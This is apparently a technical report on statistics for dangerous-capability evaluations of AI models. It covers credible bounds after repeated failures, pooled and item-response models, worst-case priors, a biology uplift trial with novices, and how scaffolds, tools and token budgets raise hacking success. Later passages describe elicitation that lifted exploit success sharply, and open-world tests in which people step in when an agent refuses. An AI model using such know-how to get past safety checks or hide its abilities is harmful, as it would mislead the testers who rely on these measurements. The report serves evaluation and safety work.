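With a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, each success adds one to *a* and each failure adds one to *b*. When *a* is 1 and all *n* trials fail, the 95% credible bound is $1-0.05^{1/(b+n)}$, which is the exact confidence bound for *b* + *n* failures. A Beta(1, *b*) prior therefore lowers the bound as much as *b* extra failures would.

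The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all success rates as equally likely and counts as one extra failure. If the model's success rates on similar tasks follow Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%, testers might use that as the prior instead. Or they might assign a 50% probability to the model being unable to do the task at all, and spread the other 50% evenly over all rates from 0 to 1.

Under this half-zero prior, ten failures are certain if the rate is zero. If it is not, they have an average probability of 1/11. The posterior probability of a zero rate is therefore

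$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5/11} = \frac{11}{12} \approx 91.7\%$$

The remaining 1/12 follows Beta(1, 11), so the credible bound *u* solves $\frac{1}{12}(1-u)^{11} = 0.05$, which gives 4.5%.

| Prior | 95% credible bound after ten failures | Chance of a success in the next ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 23.8% | 47.6% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 14.6% | 34.5% |
| Half-zero | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The ten failures are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the priors.

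With more data, the bounds from the two beta priors soon converge, and both are 0.30% after 1,000 failures. With the half-zero prior, however, the probability of a zero rate reaches 95% after only 18 failures, so the credible bound falls to exactly zero while the exact confidence bound is still 15.3%.

A success rate of exactly zero usually means one too small to matter. If the testers replace zero with one in a million, ten failures still give a bound of 4.5%, but at that rate an attacker who makes a million attempts has a 63% chance of success instead of none.

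The uniform prior is not neutral either. It gives ten straight failures a probability of only 9%, which is oddly low for a task that no model has ever completed. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from AISI, that a uniform prior is often unreasonable because testers usually know something about a task's difficulty or how related models performed. They recommend stating the prior openly and checking whether the results it predicts are plausible.

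### How results on other tasks enter the calculation

A hierarchical model lets testers estimate the prior for each task from the results on the others. In Bowyer and colleagues' version, each task has its own success rate, drawn from a shared beta distribution with mean *m* and concentration *d*. A large *d* means the tasks have similar rates. Testers put priors on *m* and *d*, then use the results from all the tasks to update *m*, *d* and every task's rate together.

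If *m* and *d* are known, the estimated rate for a task with *k* successes in *n* trials is

$$\frac{dm+k}{d+n} = \frac{n}{d+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n} + \frac{d}{d+n}\cdot m$$

This is a weighted average of the task's own success rate and the mean for all tasks. The fewer trials a task has, the more its estimate moves towards the mean, an effect called shrinkage. The table uses a mean of 10% and a concentration of 10, which is the Beta(1, 9) distribution again.

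| Failures on the task | Estimated rate | 95% bound from this task alone | 95% bound with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | none | 28.3% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 77.6% | 23.8% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 25.9% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 2.95% | 2.7% |

Pooling helps most when a task has few trials. With two failures, pooling cuts the bound by more than two thirds, but with a hundred, the bound hardly changes.

The prior's concentration matters as much as its mean. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on 165 GAIA tasks, ten times per task for each setting, and found that a model usually either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. A Beta(0.1, 0.9) prior fits this kind of pattern. Its mean is also 10%, but it puts the success rate below 1% for about 62% of tasks and above 50% for about 8%. With this prior, ten failures give a bound of 5.4% instead of 14.6%, because a model that could do the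 task would probably have succeeded by then.

Testers therefore need some successes on related tasks to estimate how much the rates vary, just as they do to estimate the within-task correlation. Without any successes, the bound depends on the prior for *d*.

### Frameworks for AI evaluations

HiBayES can pool results at several levels, such as questions within a benchmark and benchmarks within a subject. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It got about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions right. A plain average would be about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two subjects' scores, with an interval wide enough to include both.

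*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, another AISI tool, which uses a hierarchical model to decide when a test has enough data. By default, it stops testing a group of tasks when the 97% credible interval for their average success rate is narrow enough, for example five percentage points wide. In nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials, optstop would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the average score by only 0.6 points.

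Checking the data repeatedly can invalidate a confidence bound, but it does not invalidate a credible bound if the testers fixed the prior in advance. The reason for stopping makes no difference because the posterior depends only on the prior and the results, though the bound is still unreliable if the prior is poor.

Early stopping is risky when success is rare, because the interval can become narrow before the first success appears. Therefore, if the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings had a rate low enough to trigger this rule, but Pilditch tested it separately.

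Other details make optstop less suitable for claims about very rare successes. In simulations with true rates between 10% and 90%, its 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, and Pilditch warns that intervals may also be too narrow near 0%. To keep the calculation stable, the software keeps each task's estimated rate at or above about 0.25%, so it can't support a claim that the rate is lower.

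Milletarì and Kundu use a hierarchy without priors. Their framework divides an evaluation into scenarios, such as retail or banking, tasks within each scenario, and repeated runs of each task. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{NM}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. Only more tasks can shrink the first term.

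In their numerical example, Milletarì and Kundu drew success rates for 20 tasks uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 runs of each. The average score was 48.3%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave the same average but a standard error of only 2.5 points. With rates spread this widely, even unlimited runs of each of the 20 tasks would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points.

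This framework shows how uncertain an average is, but it doesn't use results from one task to improve the estimate for another. Its estimated standard error is also still zero when every run fails.

### What failing an easier task implies

Hierarchical models of the kind above pull every task towards the same average, even if some tasks are clearly harder. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest form, a model with ability *A* succeeds at a task of difficulty *D* with probability

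$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(A-D)}}$$

The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are then $e^{A-D}$. If one task is harder than another by $\ln 20$, or about 3, every model's odds of success on the harder task are a twentieth of its odds on the easier one.

Suppose testers have learned from other models that the odds of success are 20 times lower on one task than on another, and a new model fails the easier task ten times. With 95% confidence, its success rate on the easier task is at most 25.9%, which corresponds to odds of 0.35. Its odds on the harder task are then at most 0.0175, so its success rate there is at most 1.7%. Testers would need more than 170 failures on the harder task itself to get a bound that low.

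Failures on the harder task imply much less about the easier one. After ten failures on the harder task, the model could still have a success rate of up to 87.5% on the easier one.

To estimate the difference in difficulty, testers need models that sometimes succeed at both tasks. If no model has completed the harder task, the results give only a lower limit on its difficulty. Pilditch cites a method of this type that cuts the number of test questions by up to 90%. But these methods usually need a set of tasks whose difficulty is already known, which may not exist for a new or safety-critical test.

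Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, raise another problem with item response theory, which measures ability and difficulty relative to the systems tested. A model's estimated ability can therefore change when testers add other models to the comparison, and new AI systems appear all the time.

A single ability score can also hide the reason for a failure. Burden and colleagues describe an agent that has to reach a reward hidden behind a wall. It must understand that the reward still exists, remember where it is and navigate to it. If the agent fails but does well on other tests of memory and navigation, it probably doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist, and it will probably fail other tasks that require this.

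Their method estimates separate abilities from how an agent's success varies with the demands of the tasks. They applied it to 68 agents from a competition on 69 tasks in a simulated arena. In their model, success requires both navigation and vision, so they multiply the chances of succeeding at each, then allow for noise. Agents with middling scores sometimes differed noticeably in the two abilities.

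Success rates on individual steps matter for predicting how later models will perform. Suppose an attack requires a model to find a flaw and then exploit it, and the model has a 1% chance of finding the flaw and a 90% chance of exploiting it once it has. Its overall success rate is 0.9%. A successor that finds the flaw half the time would succeed 45% of the time without being any better at exploiting it.

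### When similar tasks and earlier models mislead

Pooling assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, testers would have no reason to expect a higher success rate on one task than on another. A rare dangerous skill may break this assumption without the testers knowing.

Suppose a model's success rates on a large set of hacking tasks follow Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%. On one further task its true rate is 20%, and it succeeds once in ten trials. Those ten trials alone give an exact upper bound of 39.4%. Pooling them with the results from the other tasks gives an estimated rate of 1.8% and a credible bound of 4.3%, less than a quarter of the true rate. Testers could easily make this mistake, because a model with a 20% success rate succeeds at most once in ten trials about 38% of the time.

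Testers could reduce the error by allowing for exceptions. Suppose they give each task a 5% chance of belonging to a separate group whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One success in ten attempts then raises the bound only from 4.3% to 6.6%, because it hardly changes the probability that the task is an exception. Three successes would raise that probability to about 90%. The allowance therefore helps little until the model has succeeded several times.

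Pilditch suggests dividing dissimilar tasks into smaller groups. This works when testers know which tasks differ, for example because some are labelled as harder. It helps less when the model has a skill that nobody expected.

The same change to a model can also have different effects in different areas. When Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, its average success rate rose by 3.9 percentage points on retail tasks and 14.5 points on banking support. Anyone who used the retail gain to predict the banking gain would have badly underestimated it.

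Results from earlier models can mislead in the same way. Luettgau and colleagues suggest basing priors partly on past results from the same family or developer. With a uniform prior, Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures at The Last Ones would give a posterior of Beta(1, 11). If testers had used this as the prior for Claude Mythos Preview and it had also failed ten times, their credible bound would have been 13.3% instead of 23.8%, because they would have counted the older model's failures as if the newer one had made them. In fact, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts.

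If testers are confident that one model is at least as capable as another in the same test, the stronger model's failures are also evidence about the weaker one, but the weaker model's failures don't show what the stronger one can't do. Testers who want to use an earlier model's failures can count each as a fraction of a failure, but they have to choose the fraction without knowing how much the new model has improved.

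### Choosing the worst prior that fits

Researchers who assess safety-critical software face a similar problem, because they often judge systems that have never failed in testing. They developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who have some prior beliefs but not a complete prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim after the test.

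For a dangerous capability, the event to worry about is the model's success. Suppose testers believe with probability *w* that its success rate is at most *a*, and want to show that the rate is at most some higher limit *c*. The worst prior puts all of *w* at *a*, the rate in the believed range that makes a run of failures least likely. It puts the rest just above *c*, which breaks the claim but makes the failures as likely as possible. After *n* failures, the testers' confidence that the rate is at most *c* is at least

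$$\frac{w(1-a)^n}{w(1-a)^n+(1-w)(1-c)^n}$$

Setting this to 95% gives the limit *c* for ten failures, or the number of failures needed for a limit of 1%.

| Belief before the test | Worst-case 95% bound after ten failures | Failures needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% sure that the rate is zero | 25.5% | 293 |
| 80% sure that the rate is zero | 14.4% | 156 |
| 80% sure that the rate is at most 0.1% | 14.5% | 173 |
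| 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.1% | 7.3% | 83 |
| 80% sure that the rate is at most 1% | 15.3% | no number is enough |

After ten failures, the half-zero prior gave a bound of 4.5%. That prior assumes a 50% chance that the rate is zero and spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates, most of which ten failures make very unlikely. Testers who can defend only the first assumption get a bound of 25.5%, barely below the exact bound of 25.9%.

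In the last row, the belief and the claim use the same limit. The worst prior then puts all the probability at 1% or just above it. Failures are almost equally likely at these rates, so confidence stays at 80% however many trials the testers run. For trials to raise it, the testers need some prior confidence in a lower limit than the one they want to establish.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) works out the worst case for a different quantity, the chance that software will run without failure in future. The same approach can put an upper bound on an attacker's chance of success. If testers are 80% sure that a model's success rate is zero and it fails ten times, the worst-case chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts is 5.6%. For the next 1,000 attempts it is 19.1%, just below the 20% chance the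 testers gave to a nonzero rate before the test.

The worst prior depends on the quantity being calculated, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst prior for one quantity to calculate another always errs towards optimism. With the same 80% belief and ten failures, the worst prior for the claim that the rate is at most 1% puts the remaining 20% just above 1%, which implies a 0.18% chance of success on the next attempt. The worst prior for the chance of success on the next attempt puts the 20% at a rate of about 10% and gives a chance of 0.80%, more than four times as high.

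The method still depends on testers' beliefs, and different versions need different ones. The version in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* also requires assessors to state how confident they are that the trials depend on one another. For ordinary software, belief in a near-zero failure rate can come from experience with similar systems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research that uses a system's safe record before a software change to support claims about the changed version, assuming the change was an improvement. For dangerous capabilities, improvement usually weakens such claims, because a new AI model that improves on the last one is more likely to succeed at the harmful task.

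## What follows when a trial with people finds no effect?

When the concern is that someone will misuse a model, the model's own success rate is only part of the evidence, because the person may be unable to use the model's advice or may not need it. An uplift trial measures how much difference the model makes. Researchers randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model, then compare how many people in each group succeed.

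*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that a trial with people can establish that risk is low if the model "does not appear to enable" the threat. A trial could meet that condition by showing that the model makes little difference, or by being too small to show anything.

### Nine successes among 153 people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks from late June to late August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of biology tasks. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the safety classifiers that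 normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but language models were blocked. The staff who scored the results did not know who was in which group.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The *P* value was 0.759, which means if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. It does not mean there is a 76% probability that the models made no difference.

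The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a gain of 6.9 points would roughly double that rate.

The trial did rule out some large effects. Hong and colleagues had planned it around a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and the experts and forecasters they cite expected a rise from 12% to 27%. Both gains, 21.6 and 15 percentage points, are far outside the interval. Four successes among 77 people also give an exact one-sided upper bound of 11.5% on the success rate with the models, regardless of how the other group did. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, reports that the result led several people to lower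 their estimates of the risk somewhat. They had good reason to, even though the trial did not show that the models were useless.

Because so few people completed the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues later fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that the AI models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit is 85.5%. They call the likely uplift modest, but the interval includes a doubling of the chance of success.

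An estimate for one task also doesn't measure the effect on a whole project. If the models made each of three stages 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and the stages' success rates could be multiplied, the project would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed. For the three core tasks in this trial, the Bayesian model gives a lower ratio, 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The people with models also tended to get further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached the step. On one task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider and the *P* value was 0.025. But Hong and colleagues compared four tasks as secondary outcomes and didn't correct for the number of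 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would require a *P* value below 0.0125, so these results suggest a benefit on that task but don't establish it.

### Why rare success weakens a trial

The power of an uplift trial depends heavily on how often people succeed without a model. If the success rates are $p_0$ without the model and $p_1$ with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

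$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

For a one-sided test with a 5% error rate and 80% power, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.842. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% then requires $6.18 \times 0.1375/0.0025$, or about 340 people per group.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group | Expected successes, both groups |
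|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 62 | 37 |
| 5% | 10% | 340 | 51 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,820 | 55 |

To detect a doubling from 5%, a trial therefore needs about 680 people, or about 940 for 90% power. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used needs somewhat more. The last column shows that when success is rare, detecting a doubling takes roughly 50 successes, however many people it takes to get them, and this trial had nine.

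Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

If nobody had succeeded in either group, the ratio of the success rates would have been undefined, and the trial could not have ruled out even a hundredfold increase. The 77 failures with the models would still have put an upper bound of 3.8% on the success rate in that group. A trial with very few successes can therefore put a tighter limit on how often people succeed with a model than on how much the model helps them.

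### Setting the largest tolerable effect

In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that the two groups have the same success rate and look for evidence against that. If the evidence is weak, they keep that assumption, so a small or careless trial is more likely to find "no effect". In an equivalence trial, they instead assume that the difference is too large to tolerate until the data show otherwise.

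*Through the looking glass*, an article on medical trials, explains that no finite trial can show that two rates are exactly equal. Researchers instead choose a margin, *M*, and call two treatments equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −*M* and +*M*. A non-inferiority trial checks only one end of that interval. The usual question in medicine is whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than the margin, so Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, require the lower confidence limit to be above −*M*.

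For a dangerous capability, the other end matters, because it does no harm if a model makes attackers less successful. The claim to establish is

$$p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{internet}} < M$$

and the trial supports it if the upper confidence limit is below *M*. Testers can set the tolerance as a ratio instead. Applied to the main result of the trial by Hong and colleagues, the test gives:

| Largest tolerable effect | Upper limit of the 95% interval | Shown to be smaller? |
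|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 6.9 points | Yes |
| 5 percentage points | 6.9 points | No |
| Five times the success rate | 2.62 times | Yes |
| Twice the success rate | 2.62 times | No |

*Non-inferiority trials*, a review of medical journals, quotes reporting guidelines that allow a two-sided 90% interval if researchers accept a one-sided error rate of 5% instead of 2.5%. Using that interval here would lower the limit from 6.9 to about 5.4 points, which is still above a tolerance of 5.

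Forecasts could help in choosing the tolerance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Anyone who considers a doubling unacceptable would need a tolerance well below fivefold.

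It also matters whether the tolerance is set in percentage points or as a ratio, because a small increase in points can be a large relative increase when few people would succeed without the model. If 1,000 people attempted the task, a tolerance of 5 percentage points would allow 50 extra successes. If only one of them would have succeeded without the model, successes could rise from 1 to 51, a 51-fold increase.

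*Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, another medical article, recommends that researchers specify and justify the margin before the trial. Otherwise they could see an upper limit of 6.9 points and then set the margin at 7. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect an improvement and set no margin, so the table illustrates the method with a test they did not plan.

Strict tolerances also require large trials. Suppose 5% of people succeed in each group and the model truly makes no difference. Researchers need about 240 people per group for an 80% chance that the one-sided 95% upper limit on the model's effect falls below 5 percentage points. For a limit below 1 point, they need nearly 6,000 per group.

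### When the trial could not have found a benefit

A larger sample does not help if the trial cannot detect a real benefit, a problem that *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* calls a lack of assay sensitivity. If participants ignored the model, both groups would do equally well, and a large trial would pass an equivalence test even if the model would be very useful to someone who used it.

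Some evidence suggests that the laboratory trial did not have this problem. People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and completed one task about six days sooner on average (*P* = 0.02), so the trial could detect at least some benefits. But 40% of them never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and all of them had only four hours of training in using language models.

Hong and colleagues report that people who used the models more did not do significantly better on that task, and they take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But this null result also has a wide interval. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use may have helped a good deal.

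### Do other trials narrow the range?

A second trial with novices found a clear benefit, but on tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% (odds ratio 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That is about 3.4 times the accuracy, above the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62 times, so the difference between the trials is probably not just due to the small number of successes in the laboratory. The models seem to have helped less with the laboratory work than with the questions, and a result from one kind of task can't narrow the range of plausible effects for the other.

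Other laboratory studies are too small to help. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier ones as rare, short or limited to pilots with ten people or fewer. Developers had done little more by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Graders scored the plans in detail, which provides more information per person than recording success or failure. But if the trial had recorded only success or failure, and 5% of people succeeded without a model, a group of ten without one would have averaged half a success. If the model doubled the success rate, a group of ten using it would have averaged one.

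There seems to be no later laboratory trial of similar size, so the range from Hong and colleagues is still the best available for hands-on work by novices. It applies to models from mid-2025.

### Why the result does not carry over to newer models

Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Even if the trial had proved that the models' effect was small, the result would have applied only to models that were already being replaced.

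There is also direct evidence that the newer models give better advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and were much worse at handling poorly written prompts. They conclude that future trials could find more uplift. How much more is unknown, because novices may still be unable to carry out the better advice.

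METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker benchmark tests for the models released in between. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, though METR expects later ones to be faster. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a danger. Developers who have published a model's weights cannot do that, so they would need the evidence before release.

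## Does a bound from one test configuration cover other ways of using the model?

Ten failures at The Last Ones put an upper bound of 25.9% on Claude Opus 4.6's success rate, but only with the scaffold, tools and budget of up to 100 million tokens that AISI used. The bound doesn't apply if someone gives the model better tools or a larger budget, or trains it further, and more failures in AISI's configuration would not change that.

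Write *p*(*c*) for the success rate in configuration *c*, and *C* for the set of all configurations that a particular actor could use. Trials in one configuration, $c_0$, put an upper bound on $p(c_0)$. The claim that this actor can't get the model to do the task is about the best configuration in the whole set:

$$\max_{c\,\in\,C}\; p(c) < \text{threshold}$$

Suppose a model always succeeds in exploiting a certain software flaw when it has a debugger (a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs) and never succeeds without one. Testers who leave out the debugger could record a million failures and conclude that the success rate without one is below 0.0003%, but the rate with one would still be 100%. A model that always fails, with or without a debugger, would produce the same million failures, so the testers couldn't use these results to tell the two models apart.

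The set *C* depends on the actor. A customer of an online service can change the prompt and build a scaffold, while someone who has the model's weights can also retrain it. Failed attempts may therefore support a claim about customers but not one about someone who steals the weights.

### The effect of the compute budget

Of all the configuration choices, compute budget has the best-measured effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests of frontier models on short hacking tasks at different token budgets. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. About 8% of the tasks had no successes until the budget reached at least 10 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 5 million would have recorded only failures on them.

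Longer tasks take more tokens. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person needs. The number of tokens grows roughly in proportion to that time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week of work billions. By this rule, a 20-hour task like The Last Ones needs about 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million. So any number of failures at 2.5 million tokens would be almost no evidence about what a model can do with 100 million.

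Testers can use this relationship to check whether a planned budget is large enough, though individual tasks vary widely around the trend and AISI has examined only two fields. If a model works the same way whatever its token limit, a bound from a large budget also covers smaller ones, because a run that fails with 100 million tokens would also have failed with 10 million.

AISI's budget of 100 million tokens was enough for some models to finish The Last Ones, but Opus 4.6 might get further with more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that three of the five models tested on The Last Ones, including Opus 4.6, were still completing more steps as they approached the limit, though it counts growth of as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Larger budgets are practical, since AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild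 existing software from scratch.

The same paper measures how much models gain on other benchmarks when testers go beyond the usual budget. The table shows the average gain across six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
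| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied a lot from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Compute also matters on the two software benchmarks, where the gains were small but the usual budgets are already large. AISI reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%.

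On HealthBench, longer runs made almost no difference, but dividing the full token budget among ten independent runs instead of using it all in one raised the share of conversations with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. A tester who tried only longer runs would have wrongly concluded that extra compute could not help. On FrontierMath, the newest models did slightly worse when the budget was split. The best way to allocate tokens depends on the task and the model, so testers can't find a model's maximum performance by increasing one setting.

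A model can also gain more from a single run if it gets feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised success by 9 points without feedback, and by 25 points when they learned whether each answer was correct.

Other studies disagree about whether gains from longer runs continue. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), all four agent systems kept finding better solutions as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. But at the largest budgets, they gained less from a longer run than they would have from more independent attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that performance plateaus in longer runs, and that separate attempts help less than they could because models often fail to pick out their own correct answers. That study left out methods that shorten the record of earlier work, whereas AISI's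 researchers had the model replace old parts of the record with a summary. This may explain part of the difference, in which case the plateau is specific to runs that don't shorten the record.

### When a new setup changed the result

The jump from 5% to 100% that Barnett and Thiergart cite starts from a result in *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests from Meta (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo had an average score of 0.05 on the tests that involved exploiting a buffer overflow. The model read a whole source file and had to reply with only an answer, so it could not reason in writing or run the program.

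Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, repeated this test and then ran it with a scaffold called Naptime. Naptime gave models room to reason, a code browser, a debugger and a tool for running Python programs. The table shows the average score for a single attempt and for the best of 20 attempts.

| Model | Original setup, 1 attempt | Original setup, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
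|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The scores in the original setup make the models look better than they were, because every solution Glazunov and Brand obtained there earned only partial credit. GPT-4 Turbo produced no complete solution in 20 attempts at each test. With Naptime, it solved every test within ten attempts.

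The tools hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, so testers who tried only that model might have dismissed them. Gemini 1.5 Flash mainly needed clearer instructions. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score after 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 on a second group of tests with Naptime and 20 attempts, but some of that improvement was less meaningful because many of the test programs could be crashed in an easy way that Meta had not intended. Without those easy crashes, the score was 0.55. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models had to improve substantially before they could make a real difference to security researchers. The original scores were far too low, but the corrected ones did not show that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous.

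A later case involves four research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark built by METR. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and a score of 1 matches an expert's. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, notes that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. In its system card for the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reports a score of 0.24 and describes the improvement as very mild and within the noise. The difference between the two testers' scores for the older model (0.30) was about ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests (0.03).

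Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. But elicitation may not explain the whole gap between Anthropic's scores and METR's, because Anthropic had modified the tasks and warns that the scores aren't directly comparable due to differences in infrastructure.

The same system card also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four network-hacking challenges in up to 30 attempts each. With a scaffold that handled the low-level details of an attack, it stole all the target data from two of three larger simulated networks within five attempts. Failing on small networks with ordinary tools therefore did not rule out success on larger ones with better tools, though the comparison doesn't measure the scaffold's effect because the networks were different.

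### Covering configurations that nobody tested

Testers can cover more configurations by drawing them at random. Suppose they pick 299 prompts at random from a large collection, run each once, and see only failures. With 95% confidence, the average success rate over the collection is below 1%, so at most 2% of the prompts can work half the time or more. As with tasks drawn at random, this does not limit the success rate of the best prompt. The guarantee also covers only the collection, which won't include a scaffold like Naptime if nobody has thought of one yet.

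Testers can instead list the configurations that worry them and run 299 trials in each, which would take 5,980 trials for twenty configurations. If every trial fails, they can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below 1% even in the best configuration on the list. As with a list of tasks, they don't need to correct for the number of configurations.

Testers can save work by searching for the best configuration first. In METR's elicitation guidelines, they improve the model's setup on one set of tasks, then run the best-performing version on a separate set. This assumes that the best version for the practice tasks is also the best for the dangerous task. Testers also need some successes or partial progress to guide the search, so they may have to practise on easier tasks.

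*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends a small number of long, realistic attempts, with people stepping in when a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a technical breakdown stops the agent. It describes the aim as finding the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve, meaning the best performance anyone can get from them. In this report's terms, the performance found this way is a lower bound on the maximum of *p*(*c*).

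Fine-tuning, or further training on relevant examples, can bring out abilities that prompts don't. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it may work for abilities that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known kinds of software flaw. They argue that it can't systematically bring out an ability to find new kinds of flaw, because nobody has examples to train on. A failure after fine-tuning is evidence that the model lacks an ability only if the training was good enough to reveal it.

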